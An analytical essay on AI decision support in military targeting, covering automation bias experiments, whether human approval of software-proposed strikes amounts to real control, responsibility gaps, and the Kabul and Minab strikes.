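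That makes his intent decisive. He could be a farmer clearing an irrigation ditch while it is cool. Suppose one in 20 men who dig beside this road at night is planting a bomb, so the odds are 1 to 19. He then carries something heavy to the hole, which a bomber is 20 times as likely to do as any other digger. The odds are now 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. Later he runs a wire from the hole to a wall, which a bomber is ten times as likely to do, and the probability rises to about 91%.

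Defenders of delegation could let software do this calculation, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would call prediction. But the factors of 20 and ten have to be estimated, and few armies have records of hundreds of similar nights in which somebody later checked the hole. With so little data, this is a task for which Goldfarb and Lindsay consider automation risky. If the commander thinks killing a farmer is nine times as bad as missing a bomber, his threshold is 90%, and the result of 91% just passes it. If the factor for the wire is eight instead of ten, the result is about 89% and he should hold fire. A human analyst would also have to guess these numbers, but she could tell the commander that they are guesses.

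To judge proportionality, a commander needs an estimate of the harm to the family and must decide whether it is excessive compared with the military advantage of stopping one bomb. Software can estimate how far the blast will reach and how many people probably sleep in the house, and analysts already use tables for this. Both sides could delegate that estimate. Arkin would like to build such legal limits into machines. Sparrow objects that whether the harm is excessive depends on what the attack would achieve, what other weapons are available and what happens if nobody attacks, all of which can change overnight.

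Suppose instead that the analysts know the man is a fighter and can see that he is digging a grave. Under American rules he is still a lawful target, so a program that checks only membership would approve the strike. Wood and Rebera would want a person to see the grave before anyone fires, even though that person might decide to attack anyway.

The commander must also decide whether to strike now or wait. If a convoy is five minutes away, he can stop it by radio. If a civilian bus is coming, he may have no way to warn it, and 30 people could die if he waits. Supporters and critics of delegation could both let software track the traffic and calculate how much time is left. Critics would still have a person decide whether to strike or wait, because that decision depends on how much risk to accept and for whom.

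Arkin's first argument for machines was that they don't have to protect themselves, and it applies well here. The commander can close the road and send a small unarmed drone or a ground robot to look into the hole. He may lose the machine if there is a bomb, but he won't have killed a farmer who was only digging an irrigation ditch.

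## What a human approval adds

The commander watching the road could send a robot to look into the hole before deciding. An officer who approves targets that software proposes may have far less information. In an invented scene in MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines*, a chatbot tells a commander that a truck has entered an area from which the enemy may fire rockets. The chatbot has already told an artillery unit to take aim. It reports no civilian buildings nearby, but adds that nobody has checked this. The truck is backing into a narrow passage, and a button on the screen reads "approve fire order".

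Vice President J.D. Vance told graduates of the US Air Force Academy in May 2026 that military personnel must have the final say on targeting decisions that AI assists, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, criticise the assumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it only shapes the use of force. They argue that people can't easily verify the software's recommendations for themselves when time is short.

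An approval can prevent a wrongful strike only if the officer would have refused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. Three officers review the same list in different ways:

| What the officer does | Wrong targets refused | Right targets refused | Strikes approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each target against separate evidence | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 83 | 2.4% |
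| Looks again at the image the software used | 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 99 | 9.1% |
| Refuses one in five at random | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 80 | 10% |

All three cases have a human in the loop. The officer who refuses at random turns down the most targets, but 10% of the approved strikes are still wrong, the same as if nobody had reviewed the list. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that anyone is reviewing carefully.

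### What the officer needs

*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), written by the American advocacy group ARI about the annual defence bill, asks Congress to make sure that the approving operator has enough time and information for genuine judgement. The operator also needs to be competent and free to refuse.

The information has to include evidence that the software didn't already use. An officer who looks at the image again will notice if the detector has labelled a cow as a tank. But if the software classified a building as military because of an out-of-date record, checking the same record will lead her to confirm the mistake. For the farmhouse, she would need something like another pass by the drone or the farmworker's report that a family sleeps there.

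Competence means knowing both the targets and the software. An officer may recognise launchers very well but not know that the detector was trained mostly on desert images, so she gives a score of 0.93 the same weight in snow as in desert. Just Security warns that operators may struggle to notice when an opaque system has become unreliable, particularly when they use it at great speed and scale.

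An officer's freedom to refuse depends on procedures as well as rank. If headquarters demands a written explanation for every refusal but none for an approval, a tired officer will approve more. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from a decision high up in the organisation, so retraining the officer at the screen wouldn't fix them.

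### Minutes per target

The average time available for each target is easy to calculate:

minutes per target = 60 × number of reviewers ÷ targets per hour

If four officers divide 12 targets an hour equally among themselves, each officer has 20 minutes per target. At 60 targets an hour, each has four minutes per target, and at 240, one minute.

The same formula gives the number of officers a headquarters needs. Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes, because the officer has to look at new video, search the list of protected sites and question an analyst. At 60 targets an hour, the headquarters would need 15 officers on duty at once, or 45 to cover three shifts a day. At the 1,000 decisions an hour that American army leaders hope for, it would need 250 on duty at once, though many of those decisions would be to dismiss a target and might take less time.

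Four officers who each spend 15 minutes checking a target can handle 16 targets an hour. If the software proposes 20 an hour, the queue grows by four an hour and reaches 48 by the end of a 12-hour shift. The headquarters could add officers, raise the software's threshold or let old targets lapse. The officers could also keep up by cutting each check to 12 minutes, which is the most likely outcome because they don't need permission to do it.

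Some targets need more review time than others. Four officers have 240 minutes of working time between them each hour. If 50 of 60 targets are clear cases, such as tanks in an empty desert, and take two minutes each, 14 minutes remain for each of the ten hard ones. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which cases are hard. If the software decides, a school that it confidently labels a barracks will get only two minutes of review.

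Faster software could also leave more time for checking. Ukraine's GIS Arta pairs each target with the artillery unit best placed to hit it, and MIT Technology Review reports that it cut the time from detection to fire from 20 minutes to one. An army that spent ten of the saved minutes on review would still fire after 11 minutes. Whether this works in practice depends on how long the target stays in place and whether commanders would rather use the time to attack more targets.

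ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) predicts that supervision will become rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. The group accepts that the case for military AI is serious, partly because no human team can process information as fast. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that attackers who shorten the time for verifying targets must still take precautions. This seems right when the attacker chooses to hurry. But if rockets are about to hit a town, the enemy's attack limits the time available, and the law requires only feasible precautions.

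### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known that. It can lead to errors of commission, when people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right.

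Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has rightly agreed with the last 300 recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully.

Review also becomes less useful as the software improves. Suppose an officer catches half of the wrong recommendations and refuses 5% of the right ones. If the software is right 80% of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations she stops 100 wrongful strikes and refuses 40 real targets. If it is right 99% of the time, she stops five wrongful strikes and refuses about 50 real targets. Five wrongful strikes could still kill dozens of people, and staff can look again at a target she refused. But a commander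 who mostly notices the 50 refused targets may decide that review isn't worthwhile.

In an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, someone who had spoken to Ukrainian units in several branches says they don't yet trust target recognition to work alone because it produces too many false positives. If the software does make that many mistakes, their distrust is good judgement rather than algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues also mention earlier studies by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, in which some American military samples trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. Those studies measured attitudes, which may not predict how an officer responds to an actual recommendation.

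### The aircraft-identification experiments

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested behaviour more directly in a 2022 survey experiment. They recruited 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only urban adults.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

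In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. They were told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and they could then keep or change their answer. In the other rounds they got no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Across the full sample, participants were especially likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

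In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, where Samotin works. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a small amount of extra credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

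The test of automation bias uses only the five easier rounds, because in the harder rounds a feature was completely hidden and participants couldn't always check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
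| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they leave out rounds in which the AI gave correct advice, since nobody could follow wrong advice in those. The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% include these rounds, which made up roughly half of the easier rounds. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model of 870 rounds with wrong advice. The model also accounts for participants' sex, age, practice scores, AI background and views on AI. The 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

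Even the adjusted rates may understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the total includes participants who had already picked the wrong answer and so had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues' experiment can't show how often people wrongly overruled a correct machine. The researchers describe the 44.4% and 45.1% as algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but their own counts don't support this. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice, 229 refusals would mean that cadets rejected it almost 90% of the time. It is much more likely that the 229 include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and the AI gave the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept their answers for reasons other than distrust.

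The difference in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may have helped. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but once the model accounted for whether someone was a cadet, AI background didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may also have been more motivated, or the kind of student who volunteers may be more careful.

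Skill may also explain the gap. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it, but five practice rounds are a rough measure. Skill also matters because an approval from someone who is guessing adds no information.

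Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues consider the extra trust in tested advisers well placed, and it is reasonable to trust a tested system more. But in this experiment the advisers described as tested were just as likely to be wrong as the others, so the cadets were trusting a label. An officer who reads that her targeting software passed its tests could make the same mistake if the tests took place in a different climate from where she is using it.

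There are other reasons for caution in applying these results to a headquarters:

- The participants were cadets, and most of the people who review targets are older and have more experience.
- Identifying an aircraft from three features is far simpler than judging whether a farm building hides launchers.
- Nobody would die if a participant got it wrong, and nobody had been awake for 20 hours.
- The two groups took part three years apart, during which many people started using chatbots. The authors argue that this matters little because the task hadn't changed.
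- The AI was wrong about half the time, so participants had no chance to get used to a system that is nearly always right.
- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A detector draws its box on the image first, so the officer never looks at the scene without it.

The last two probably made automation bias less common than it would be with real targeting software, although fear of killing the wrong people could make serving officers more careful than students.

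The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the machine hadn't flagged. These errors may matter more for civilians. If a program normally marks people near a target but marks nobody around the farmhouse, an officer may take that as evidence that the house is empty. She could catch the mistake only by looking for a family the program hadn't marked.

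### The USS Vincennes

The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's correct identification, can also kill civilians. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and made the wrong judgement.

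It isn't clear that the crew rejected the machine's report out of distrust. The research Arkin cites suggests scenario fulfilment, in which people dismiss information that doesn't fit the story they have settled on. More experience with the system might have helped if distrust was the cause, but a crew that had settled on a story might have dismissed a trusted officer's report just as easily.

The Vincennes crew also had more power than an officer who can only approve or refuse targets that software proposes, because the crew could attack an aircraft that the system had not identified as hostile. If the ship's rules had required both the crew and the system to identify the aircraft as hostile, the airliner would have survived.

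Such a rule would also stop a crew from shooting at a real attacker that the system had mistaken for an airliner, so a captain with seconds to decide might reasonably reject it. It suits planned strikes on buildings much better, because the staff can usually wait while somebody resolves the disagreement.

### The dispute over the approval button

Congress considered whether human approval amounts to control at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

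Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button doesn't demonstrate human control, because the person pressing it also needs information, time and the ability to challenge the system's recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts, stressed specialised training and systems that others can audit.

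A defender of human review could accept everything Mysyshyn said and still argue that armed forces can meet her conditions. Training is the remedy governments have agreed on most widely. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train the people who use or approve it, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The West Point results give some support for training, since the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did.

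Procedure may matter more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs against automation bias make people question the output and verify it independently. The review also found that oversimplified or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A headquarters could ask officers to record what they think a building is before showing them the software's label. It could also show them the evidence the software left out, or have a second officer argue against the strike.

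All of this takes time. If recording a first opinion takes two minutes, an officer with one minute per target can't do it. Training can make her more competent, but she would still lack the time and a second source. So the reply works only if commanders are willing to attack fewer targets or assign more people to review them. Vance's demand that personnel keep the final say doesn't require commanders to do either.

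### What nobody has measured in a real operation

Kahn and colleagues write that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI remains limited, and they call their study the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. Oliverio reported that Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA described a similar problem with real strikes at the hearing, telling the commission that the ability to tell whether AI contributed to a particular case of civilian harm is limited.

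The dispute over whether Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender shows why basic records matter. To learn what its officers' approvals add, a military would have to log, for each recommendation, what the officer saw, how long she took, which other evidence she opened and what she decided. It would then have to find out whether she was right, including about the targets she refused. A log of only completed strikes would omit the launchers that officers mistook for lorries and the wrongful strikes they prevented.

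Armed forces could learn a good deal from exercises in which they slip known mistakes into the list of targets and count how many the officers approve. They would need to plant many, because even if officers refused all of 50 planted mistakes, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 6%. If the software made 1,000 mistakes in a war, that rate would mean up to 60 wrongful strikes.

Errors of omission would need a separate test, because a list of recommendations doesn't include what the software missed. Analysts would have to search a random sample of the video without the software's boxes and count the launchers and families it had left out. They would also have to search the video of targets that officers had already approved, to see how often someone had noticed a family that the software missed.

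## Who answers for a wrong strike

If a strike kills a family that the analysts failed to notice, the surviving relatives may want a trial, an apology or compensation. Each depends on different facts, so the relatives can have a good case for one and none for another.

### What each kind of responsibility requires

Criminal guilt falls on individuals and usually depends on what they knew and intended. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale cite the legal scholar Adil Haque, who argues that these rules let careless attackers go free. A soldier who never considered whether civilians were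 present lacks both the intent and the knowledge the crime requires, so a court would have to acquit him even if his mistake was unreasonable.

Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the statute. American troops answer mainly to their own courts-martial, which can also punish neglect of duty.

A commander who orders a crime is guilty of it himself, and command responsibility can also make him liable for crimes he did not order. Under the Rome Statute, he is responsible if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing a crime or about to commit one, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it investigated. "Should have known" is easier to prove than knowledge, but a subordinate must still have committed a crime. If everyone below the commander is cleared because of an honest mistake, he is not liable under this rule.

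A state can be responsible for a wrong strike even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible when its conduct breaches one of its obligations, and its conduct includes whatever its armed forces do. If they skipped a feasible check on a target, the state has broken its duty to verify targets, even if everyone involved meant well. It then owes reparation, but victims have few places to claim it. American law, for instance, excludes most claims that arise from combat.

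States sometimes pay the victims' families anyway, as a gesture of condolence. These payments are voluntary, and a state can make them without admitting that it broke any law.

No court decides moral blame, and it has no fixed standard of proof. The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale think it depends on whether an action showed too little concern for the people it harmed, which is possible even if nobody meant to harm them.

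Software that produces intelligence affects these forms of responsibility very differently:

| Form of responsibility | What changes when software produced the intelligence |
|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | Proof of knowledge gets weaker, because the accused may have seen only a label that said "military" |
| Command responsibility | A program can't commit a crime, so its error alone gives the commander nothing to prevent or punish |
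| State responsibility | Little, because the forces' use of the program is still the state's conduct |
| Condolence payments | Little, if the state accepts that its weapon caused the harm |
| Moral blame | The question becomes whether relying on the program showed enough care |

Suppose an analyst writes to a commander that a building on the target list is now a school, and the commander attacks it anyway. Prosecutors could use her message to prove what he knew. Suppose instead that no analyst looks, and a program displays the building as a barracks even though it holds pictures of the building's playground. No person has concluded that the building is a school, so prosecutors could argue only that the commander should have looked, which on Haque's reading of the Rome Statute is not enough.

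Better software can make even carelessness harder to prove, because relying on a program that is nearly always right looks reasonable. But testing can produce evidence against a commander. Suppose tests show that 1% of the targets a program proposes are wrong, and she approves 1,000 of its proposals. She can honestly say she was 99% sure of each target, but she should expect about ten wrong strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of none is about one in 23,000.

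So she knows that she will hit some wrong buildings, but not which ones. A criminal court that examines each attack separately may find no guilty knowledge in any of them. Her knowledge of the total still matters in judging her moral blame and whether the state took enough precautions. Armies that relied on human analysts seldom had an error rate that anyone could use against them.

### The Kabul inquiry

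The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how little accountability there can be when people make the mistake. The strike killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. The Pentagon at first defended it, then admitted the error on 17 September, after journalists had investigated.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the inquiry. He traced the confirmation bias to assumptions officials made while tracking a white Toyota Corolla through the city for eight hours, including the assumption that it was the car they were looking for. The video showed at least one child near the site minutes before the strike. Said called the strike an "honest mistake" and found no violation of the law of war.

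In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not discipline anyone. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had accepted the advice of two senior commanders, and his spokesman attributed the deaths to a breakdown in process rather than negligence or misconduct. By contrast, the military had reprimanded several officers after the Uruzgan strike in 2010.

The Kabul strike is evidence that, even without AI, an organisation can investigate a strike, accept that it killed ten innocent people and conclude that no individual has to answer for it. It is weaker evidence for Talbert and Wolfendale's suggestion that targeting algorithms and policies contributed to the strike, because the findings they cite describe people who misread video.

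### When an honest mistake excuses

The legal defence of honest mistake is older than drones. After the Second World War, an American tribunal tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for devastating northern Norway. It acquitted him of that charge because, given the conditions as they appeared to him at the time, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was militarily necessary.

Lawyers disagree about what the Rendulic rule requires. Yasmin Naqvi, whom Talbert and Wolfendale follow, thinks it contains two tests: whether the commander sincerely held the belief, and whether a reasonable commander who had tried in good faith to check the information could have held it. Marko Milanovic thinks the law of armed conflict requires only that the mistake be honest. On his view, a state might also escape responsibility for some careless mistakes.

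Talbert and Wolfendale argue that even a reasonable and honest belief may not settle who is to blame. An organisation can arrange its work so that everyone's belief is reasonable and the result is still wrong. A drone pilot usually doesn't know why someone chose a target or how others judged the risk to civilians. If the military has also covered up earlier mistakes, the pilot has no reason to distrust the process.

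The political scientist Neta Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from "systemic collateral damage", accidents that keep recurring because of an organisation's rules and practices. Her best evidence is that the number of civilians American forces killed rose and fell as they changed their rules of engagement and procedures. If the deaths had been unavoidable, changing the rules would have made little difference.

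To judge whether a military cares enough, Talbert and Wolfendale propose that American planners should show foreign civilians at least as much concern as they would expect an enemy to show American civilians. Talbert and Wolfendale think current practice falls far short, and conclude that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes can be excused as honest mistakes.

The philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy argue that military life can distort people's judgement so badly that it is unfair to blame them for atrocities they commit. Talbert and Wolfendale respond with the case of a torturer who sincerely believes that torture is permissible. They argue that his victim can still reasonably blame him, because his sincerity doesn't change the contempt his actions show.

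That answer works less well for mistaken strikes. The torturer knows what he is doing to his victim, while a pilot with false information doesn't know she is about to kill a farmer. Talbert and Wolfendale accept that such a pilot's belief may be honest and even reasonable. They add that people who join an organisation known to withhold morally important information take a moral risk, but that is a much smaller fault than killing someone carelessly.

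Their argument is more persuasive about the people who design the process. A general who knows that analysts keep mistaking farmers for fighters, and leaves the procedure unchanged, can't call the next such mistake a surprise. But "few if any" is stronger than their evidence supports, because they don't examine enough strikes to establish how many of them better procedures would have prevented. They also accept that genuine accidents would still happen in a military that cared as much as it should.

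### The responsibility gap

In all these cases, investigators can in principle find people whose decisions explain the deaths. Some philosophers think machines could make that impossible.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because they assume one of them can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways neither could have predicted, and it would then be unfair to hold either responsible.

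Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned users that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they can't control its choices after they hand it over. The commander doesn't control those choices either, if the weapon really makes its own. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

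Sparrow had in mind weapons with far more independence than Maven or a drone that tracks a marked lorry. Matthias's premise also fits many current systems poorly. Developers can stop a detector's learning before they deliver it, and testers can then measure how often it fails. Nobody may be able to predict its answer for a single image, but a commander can know roughly how often it makes mistakes. That knowledge is often sufficient to make her responsible for deciding to use it.

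The simplest reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that whoever deploys a system she can't fully predict accepts the risk, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. The reply depends on what she could have found out. If the supplier gave her a false error rate, or her superiors ordered her to use the software, much of the responsibility moves to them. Someone is still responsible, but the responsibility may be divided among so many people that none of them did anything serious enough to punish.

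Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven want designers to prevent the responsibility gap. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for such control. "Tracking" means that the system, including the people and institutions around it, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. For example, a targeting system should stop treating a building as a barracks once it becomes a school. "Tracing" means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

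These two conditions are more useful than simply requiring a human in the loop, because an officer can press the approval button in a system that meets neither. But they are hard to verify. Designers can't list every reason that might matter in a war, and an officer who has finished a training course may still misunderstand what the software does. Investigators can still use the theory to decide what to look for after a strike, including who wrongly believed the software had performed a check.

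In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of a crime. She proposed making states liable for such violations as "war torts", wrongs for which they must compensate victims even if nobody was at fault.

Talbert and Wolfendale see significant objections to a strict standard of this kind in the Rome Statute, because people expect a finding of liability to mean that somebody was at fault. This is a good objection to criminal punishment but a weaker one to compensation, since many legal systems already make companies pay for accidents with explosives without treating them as criminals.

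Liability could also change how an army works. Suppose, with invented figures, that one target in 100 is wrong, each wrong strike kills five civilians, and a check that catches every error costs $2,000 per target in staff time. If the army pays $3,000 for each death, skipping the check costs it an average of $150 per target in compensation. At $100,000 for each death, skipping it costs $5,000, so the check saves money. A rich state at war might pay either amount without changing anything. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that carry out the most strikes have the least reason to agree.

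The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a different injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even when the operator had little control over what happened, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

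An officer with a minute to approve each target fits her description well. The officer's name is on the approval, while the people who chose the threshold, the database and the pace of work may not appear in the record. Nobody was punished after the Kabul strike, but accountability can also fail if a military punishes the officer to show it has held somebody accountable and changes nothing else.

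### What happened at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The target went through the same kind of process as a drone's target, though no drone was involved in firing the missiles.

The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026), based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The officials spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders can't check their account against the evidence.

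The error began with an old record. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in one compound. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026) reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, a satellite photographed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

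US Central Command, which ran the attack, created the target's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Cohen and colleagues' sources. At least one American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the site kept its military classification.

In late February 2026, planners had to prepare a very large first wave of strikes quickly. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. According to the Los Angeles Times, work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes in Maven.

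Nobody from the military's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the school site. The Biden administration had built up these teams after Kabul, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. A review by these specialists wasn't mandatory, though it had become routine, and the officials could not say whether it would have exposed the mistake.

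Counts of the dead have varied. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while other reports put the total at 168. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. In September, the Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

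Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an assessment last updated on 8 October. Its researchers identified victims by name where they could, and reconstructed family trees to match siblings and parents. A total of about 156 or 157 dead is therefore better supported than the higher early figures. In March, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*) that only sources linked to the regime had confirmed any number. Her warning was fair at the time, but Airwars has since researched the names independently.

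### What part AI played

The misclassification predated Maven's role in the attack, and people had years to correct it. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts and the target lists they had built over decades. These sources said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that a building like the school would have come from an existing list.

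Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but it depends on somebody asking the software to check, and he reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of the images.

Officials cited by the Los Angeles Times in September said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies. The officials didn't know why their colleagues expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

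The March and September accounts can both be true. People let the record go out of date, and others then trusted software to catch the mistake. This would be the kind of omission error that automation bias produces, since the absence of a warning seems to have reassured them. It also closely fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, because some of the people using Maven apparently misunderstood what it could do.

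After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such software could probably have helped before the attack too, but adding it afterwards doesn't show that the company had promised it earlier.

It is not publicly known whether Maven moved the school up the list or only passed on a target that people had already chosen. It is also unclear whether a detector examined the building, whether a language model summarised the file, and what the officers who approved the attack saw on their screens. An article in Lawfare blamed the Pentagon for preventable mistakes at both Kabul and Minab, and argued that the problem was not whether the targeting process included AI. The article is right about who is responsible, but preventing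 the next mistake depends a good deal on knowing whether the software misled people or they never checked.

### Who could answer for Minab

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

The mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had missed and hit the school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The missiles hit the building planners had targeted, but this doesn't mean that the planners knew it was a school. According to the officials, the site had a military label that had not been corrected, which suggests that at least some of the planners did not know.

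The mission found that the United States had acted recklessly. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes it as saying that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission also said that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified this adequately. The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation did not mention such a commander, so either they left out something important or the mission had different evidence.

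The finding supports a stronger case against a state than against a person. Somebody in the American government noticed changes at the site in 2019, so in one sense the United States knew about them. Talbert and Wolfendale borrow from the philosopher Säde Hormio the idea that an organisation can have knowledge without realising it. But a criminal court would need proof of what a particular officer knew, and an officer who saw only the main database may never have learned about the analyst's note. If Haque is right about the Rome Statute, even a reckless officer might escape conviction for intentionally attacking civilians.

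The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. If that is true, it answers the charge of deliberate murder, but not the charge that American forces failed to look at recent pictures of the building before destroying it. Talbert and Wolfendale's test is whether American officials would excuse a foreign military that had bombed a school in Florida while relying on a ten-year-old file, and they almost certainly wouldn't.

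Decisions high in the chain of command probably mattered as much as what the final reviewers did. Somebody demanded more than 1,000 strikes in a day, and Hegseth removed most of the specialists in preventing civilian harm. Such decisions are hard to prosecute because cutting an office is not an attack, but Congress can hold officials accountable for them. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, and one of its articles linked the cuts to the school's destruction.

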